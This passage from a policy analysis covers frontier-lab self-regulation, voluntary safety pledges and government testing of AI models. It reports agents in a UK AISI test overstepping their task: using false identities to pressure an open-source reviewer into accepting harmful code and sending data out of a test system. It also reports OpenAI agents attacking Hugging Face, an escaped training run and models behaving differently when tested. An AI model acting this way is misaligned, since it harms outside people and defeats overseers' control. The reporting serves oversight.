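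5 ≥ 7(1 − d) + 3d, which means d ≥ 1/2

Two labs can keep each other careful without a regulator if each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. A lab that believes the race has an end will not give later rounds that much weight. If the first company to build an AI that rapidly improves itself wins everything, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

Cooperation also depends on each lab seeing what the other does. A lab that speeds up in secret gains 2 in each round until its rival notices, and loses 2 in each round afterwards. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, cooperation requires d^k ≥ 1/2. With a delay of four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for a delay of one round.

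InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that pausing put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders propose common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But the company's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

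The same problem undermines promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's two delay commitments and OpenAI's 2025 clause resemble the strategy in the repeated game, where each lab stays careful as long as the other does. That strategy can sustain caution if labs can see each other's conduct. If they cannot, a lab may assume its rivals are being careless and speed up, and a lab that already wanted to speed up can use the uncertainty as an excuse. With five or more labs, one careless company can lead the rest to speed up.

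Reputation can change the payoffs. Suppose customers, recruits and officials reward a careful lab with a bonus of r. If r is more than 2, a lab does better by being careful whatever the other lab does, because 5 + r exceeds 7 and 2 + r exceeds 3. If r is between 1 and 2, each lab does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one could gain from being careful while the other races. SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt their work, and the sources here give no value for r.

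A penalty of more than 2 for going fast would work as well as a bonus for care, if it applied to every lab in the race. That is part of the appeal of industry bodies whose rules legally bind their members. American rules would not apply to Chinese developers, but Amodei estimates the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, which would leave room for a limited slowdown.

In February Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. This was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without such help for a few weeks later in the year. The table also counts only the payoffs to the labs, while much of the harm from an accident falls on others, such as Hugging Face or the Australian government. Self-regulation could therefore fall short even in the best case, because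 two labs that reach the 5, 5 outcome could still be moving faster than the people exposed to the risk would choose.

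## Promises made to governments, and whether they were kept

A lab can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, but a government can object if a company breaks a promise made to it. Governments have therefore tried to strengthen self-regulation by asking companies for public commitments. The table covers the four that matter most for frontier labs.

| Pledge | Companies | What they promised | Deadline | Who checks |
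|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 | Eight commitments on risk management, accountability and transparency | February 2025 for a published safety framework | Anyone can look for the framework |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 29 September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None at signing; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its own board |
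| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | At least 6 took part | Ten principles | None | Nobody |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the first three and helped draft the fourth. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 but are not among the six companies behind the September 2026 accord.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first pledge in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their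 models could do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change.

The July promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which left out GPT-4 and everything weaker. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

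Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quickly identified weaknesses in the commitments. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist asked for a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, especially on security. Paul Scharre objected to a clause under which companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta had just released the weights of its Llama 2 model, and a version without the safeguards appeared online within a day. A company could therefore comply with the clause and still lose all control over how people used its model.

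### How the sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the agreed text. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

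The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
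| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The overall average slightly overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models, and many of those companies earned the points for marking AI-generated audio and images without doing anything. Those four points make up 13% of the total, which equals Apple's entire score. Public reporting accounts for almost a quarter of the points and weight security for only a tenth, so a company could score 90% with no evidence that it protects its model weights. If the eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49%.

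The average weight-security score is either 17% or 23%, because the paper is inconsistent about the data-analysis firm Palantir. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%. In both versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, Google and Amazon scored 33%, and Meta and Nvidia scored zero.

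The government relied on a promise from companies to protect their model weights, and most of the companies that made it have published nothing to show how they keep it. BIS announced the only federal licensing rule for weights in January 2025, never enforced it and has now removed it. The rules for chips are stricter, since anyone who ships an H100 to China without a licence risks criminal penalties, and Commerce keeps records of how many chips it has approved for each buyer. Yet a thief could get a frontier model by copying its weights once, without the thousands of smuggled chips needed to train one.

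Some of the zeros matter less because several signatories mostly use or adapt other companies' models and have few valuable weights to steal. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies in very different businesses. The low scores at Google, Amazon and Meta are harder to excuse because all three train large models of their own.

### What public evidence can miss

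A zero in the study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is also most justified for security, since a detailed account of a lab's defences would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company publicly met each of the three weight-security indicators. The others could presumably disclose as much without giving away secrets.

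The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The red-teaming indicators covered whether a company tested its models and for which dangers, but not whether it ran the tests safely, and OpenAI got full marks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the New York Times later obtained emails showing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The researchers could not have learned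 this from OpenAI's published documents.

The scores also do not measure how much the pledge changed, because a company that would have behaved the same way without signing gets the same score as one that changed course because it signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI.

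### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the next pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The group was more international, including Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. xAI also signed. One practical improvement on the White House pledge was that each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether it had done so.

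SaferAI's 2025 study scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including ten of the 16 that signed in Seoul. The six signatories it did not score are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. SaferAI may have missed or excluded a document, so this does not prove that all six failed to publish a framework. Full compliance still looks unlikely, because the International AI Safety Report also counted only 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, and SaferAI's 12 include Nvidia and Magic, which did not sign in Seoul.

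xAI's weakened framework is the clearest case of a late one, because the final version came out six months after the summit. Nobody penalised the company for that, or for releasing Grok 4 without the promised test report.

Companies kept their Seoul commitments somewhat better than their commitments on weight security, probably because they had a deadline and a document to publish. But a thin document was enough to meet the deadline, and SaferAI's low scores suggest that several were thin.

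### The accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a single page. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company undertakes to have:

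1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord covers more of a lab's work than the 2023 commitments, which mostly concerned tests before a public release. The new controls apply during training and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would clearly have violated that requirement. However, the four layers include no promise to protect model weights, the weakest point in the 2023 scores.

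The accord also leaves the audits almost undefined. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it does not set auditor qualifications, standards of independence or test methods, or require the results to be published. No agency supervises compliance. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does not specify what the board committee should do if that auditor finds something serious. Payment alone does not make an audit worthless, since public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms work to detailed legal standards that do not yet exist for AI auditors.

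For two months the accord had no deadlines. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the government's AI task force adopted its charter in October, and on 3 December it met the six signatories to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

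These dates are in an odd order, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. The first audit has no completion deadline, so the board committee may meet to review compliance without a completed audit. The companies have also not yet settled which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which recounts Semafor's reporting.

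No signatory appears to have appointed an auditor yet. Reports of the 3 December meeting treat the hiring as still to be done and name no chosen firm. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Banks face a firmer arrangement. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, gave them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

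### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles launched the newest pledge at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. It grew out of a September meeting he hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and confidential talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran afterwards. The ten principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and rigorously tested before deployment. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* quotes one of them, "Technical power confers no right to govern." Others leave to humans any decision to kill, convict or refuse medical care, and call for international agreement on red lines such as AI help with biological weapons.

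Sources disagree on whether any company formally signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. The announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers only to "participants" and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles have no deadline and no reporting duty, so a study like that of Wang and colleagues would find little in them to score. They may matter more as preparation for diplomacy. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify an AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027.

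### How a broken promise can become a legal matter

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a lab told customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but had never hired one, the FTC could bring a case for misleading customers without relying on the voluntary accord.

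The usual result is a settlement called a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. The company agrees to stop making false claims, and often to run a compliance programme that outsiders assess. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, also removed its main way of getting a federal court to make the company pay money back. If the company then breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

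Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the resulting order became final in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A lab's voluntary promise could likewise become binding, but only after the lab had broken it, the FTC had noticed and the two had settled. That process suits a false statement about privacy better than a model that might cause serious damage the first time a promise is broken.

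The FTC would also need a promise specific enough to be false. Anyone with access to a company's contracts could establish whether it had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would be hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". The new dates are therefore probably the most enforceable part of the accord, except for the one the companies only "aim" to meet. The promise also has to matter to consumers, and people harmed by an escaped agent, like Hugging Face's customers, may never have read it. A company can usually drop a promise for the future if it does so openly. Anthropic published its new policy when it withdrew its pledge to pause, so the pledge would be a weak basis for a deception case about its later conduct.

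Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC is willing to act. After the signing, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. The inquiry shows that the agency is interested in the labs, but not that it considers their safety pledges enforceable.

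California is closer to testing the idea, because Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI includes a claim about misleading safety statements under a similar state law. A ruling against OpenAI on that claim would make it riskier for any lab to go back on its public safety claims, at least in California.

### The argument over the accord

The Cato Institute calls the accord an innovative solution because it puts companies under scrutiny without a licensing office. Audits can find a faulty process before it harms anyone, and companies can change their methods as the technology changes and choose an expert auditor that has no government licence. Cato expects the FTC to enforce the accord. It adds that audit records would help a court tell recklessness from an accident that good practice at the time would not have prevented. After years of litigation, judges might treat the four layers as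 the standard of care for the whole industry, including companies that never signed.

Cato also objects that a new lab could ignore the accord, and that smaller firms had no part in writing rules that may later apply to them. The accord does not specify what the government may do, so companies do not know whether a clean audit protects them from legal action, or whether officials might respond to a poor one with an export order like the one on Anthropic's models in June. Cato therefore considers too much executive branch discretion the main danger.

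Critics think the accord commits the companies to too little. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. The National Law Review is more sympathetic to the design and says a law requiring controls and independent tests could stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. But it says a company that breaks the current accord would face no legal consequence. Cato's reliance on the FTC only partly solves this, because the agency could act against a false claim but could not order a better audit than the company had promised.

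The 2023 experience gives some basis for judging between them. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord suits its signatories fairly well, since all six build AI models. It is more precise than a promise to "protect children", although "robust" and "critical areas" still need definitions. It could prove easier or harder to verify than the 2023 pledge. An auditor with real access could find failures that do not appear in public documents, such as the hurried tests at OpenAI. But if companies keep the audit reports private, outsiders will know less about the audits than Wang and colleagues could learn about red-teaming.

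The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was only a start. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

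## Testing and security work with government institutes

Under the September accord, companies will hire their own external auditors. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test frontier models. Both examine models that ordinary customers cannot use, but neither can stop a release.

### How a joint test runs

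Joint testing begins with a voluntary agreement. CAISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Anthropic agreement therefore seems to have remained in place after the February dispute in which Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI also has a voluntary agreement with UK AISI.

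The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version of the model that customers never get. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have helped. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that tests of the three newest partners' models will take place in classified environments.

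NIST's announcement sets no minimum time for a test, but some work continues for months. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's own account, reports that UK AISI had been trying since May 2025 to defeat the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent product. The two sides worked to a weekly schedule, and the testers had tools that the public did not.

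Testers report to the developer and to other officials, and each institute decides how much to publish. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By August it had stopped publishing its reports, and members of Congress were asking why. UK AISI still publishes detailed results. The developer decides whether to release the model and can do so whatever the testers find.

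CAISI is also short of money and leadership. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. The administration has also renamed the centre, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

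Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring more funding. Neither has clearly happened yet, but if CAISI keeps its reports private, outsiders will struggle to notice any softening.

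### What the tests have found

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it over many steps without help. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. That version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

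With only ten attempts, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had done it before. Both ranges are simulations, and a real network with staff watching it may be harder to attack.

In late July, UK AISI learned that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and taken actions directed at real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, which the scores could not have shown. UK AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. As was common practice, it left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools and had the developers' misuse filters switched off.

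| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the project's reviewer, who refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

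Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it does not yet know when they realized they were dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that models can deceive people without being asked to, but weak evidence of how common this is.

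Anyone who checked only whether the agents solved the task would have missed all of this. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, similarly told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

UK AISI describes its job as finding risks before they reach the public. In this case the warning came after Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had gone back on sale on 1 July. UK AISI stresses that the public could not buy the versions it tested, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

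### What changed afterwards

The best-documented changes are at UK AISI itself. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI now expects evaluators to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitors that can block an agent while it works. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

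OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test. It attributed the incidents to test settings and controls combined with the models' growing abilities. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations at the end of August.

The range results seem to have had less effect. Anthropic already considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, so UK AISI's scores in May supported a decision the company had already made. By mid-June it had released Fable 5, relying on added safeguards. Neither decision appears to have depended on the scores. The results were still of some use to governments and companies that defend networks, which could learn from a source other than Anthropic how capable these models had become.

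CAISI's effect is much harder to judge. NIST claims that the agreements support voluntary product improvements, but it gives no example in its announcement.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created another route for testing in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

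- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the general public would have to wait longer.

Trump also specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing such a model. This protects developers less than it appears to, because it only stops officials from basing such a requirement on that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The commerce secretary's June letter to Anthropic relied on export-control law, so it did not clearly breach the text of the order. Developers could not have enforced the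 order in any case, because it creates no rights that anyone can claim in court.

Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) notes that the order was a milder version of a draft that Trump withdrew, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but institutionally significant, and as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. This leaves out the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier. The newer elements were the NSA's role and the government's part in choosing early users.

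The framework was due on 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was final. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, found that officials had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The government has not made clear whether any model has since gone through the 30-day review. The closest public example is the staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, more than a month before the framework was finished.

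Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But officials could publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who sees the model and how a developer can contest a finding, without revealing any test questions. A developer that asks in advance whether its model is covered is still better off than Anthropic was in June.

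### Model weights, software flaws and incident reports

Trump's order also covers security work that has little to do with approving models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members, who join voluntarily, would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they found and decide which repairs to distribute first. The scheme suits a period when AI models find flaws quickly, because a flaw that several companies discover separately is dangerous until someone fixes it.

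CNA reports that at their 3 December meeting about the accord, the AI task force and the six signatories also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography. They repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

There is less cooperation on protecting model weights. The order mentions theft of American intellectual property by adversaries, but it sets no security standard for the companies that hold the weights. Its most specific protections are for models that developers lend to the government, and they require suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Those rules matter because each copy held outside the lab is another that could be stolen, and CAISI often tests versions that lack safeguards.

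On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training or evaluation of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack a computer system is the target. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies count its actions as instructed and attribute the incident mainly to another cause.

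The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, sending their internet traffic through a monitored gateway and building ways to stop them quickly. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Their main worry about weights is that an agent might copy them, which ordinary defences against thieves may not prevent. Labs are not required to follow this advice, although it fits what went wrong at UK AISI in July and at OpenAI in September, when a training run continued for two hours after an escape.

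### Embedded evaluators

Government institutes usually test a lab's models. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab with access similar to an employee's, can also examine how the company behaves. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI labs. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, when the lab may already have used it internally for months. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Apollo rightly concludes that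 tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development.

Sceptics of regulation make a similar argument. Koonin thinks that requiring safety tests as a condition of release is unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, people can use a model in too many ways and the technology moves too fast. Apollo sees much the same weakness in late testing but concludes that testers need to start earlier and see more.

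#### Negotiating the terms

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the contract talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. One proposal would have had lab employees watch the evaluators at work.

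Anthropic disputed that description of its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators familiar to it controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

By mid-November both companies had announced their first arrangements.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
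|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
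| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Models, safeguards and alignment | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Six staff for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
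| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, an interpretability company | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; some findings become public |

#### How close the access comes to the promise

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. It has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company holds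 safety information it cannot publish, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

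Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe its own limits as essential. Even so, readers could be given a conclusion without being able to check the evidence for it.

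Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he argues that it does not meet Altman's promise. The evidence supports him. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a first phase, so OpenAI may still keep the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. The work doesn't seem to fulfil those commitments, since OpenAI apparently still had to hire an external auditor in December.

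Fear of dismissal could matter as much as the formal terms, because an evaluator who relies on employees to point out problems will learn less if they think they could be fired for it. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and no independent party has established who is right.

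#### Money and independence

The labs also choose and sometimes pay their evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That is about $200 million a year from each company, 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, which gives it some protection that a small nonprofit lacks, but it still has a commercial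 reason to keep Anthropic happy.

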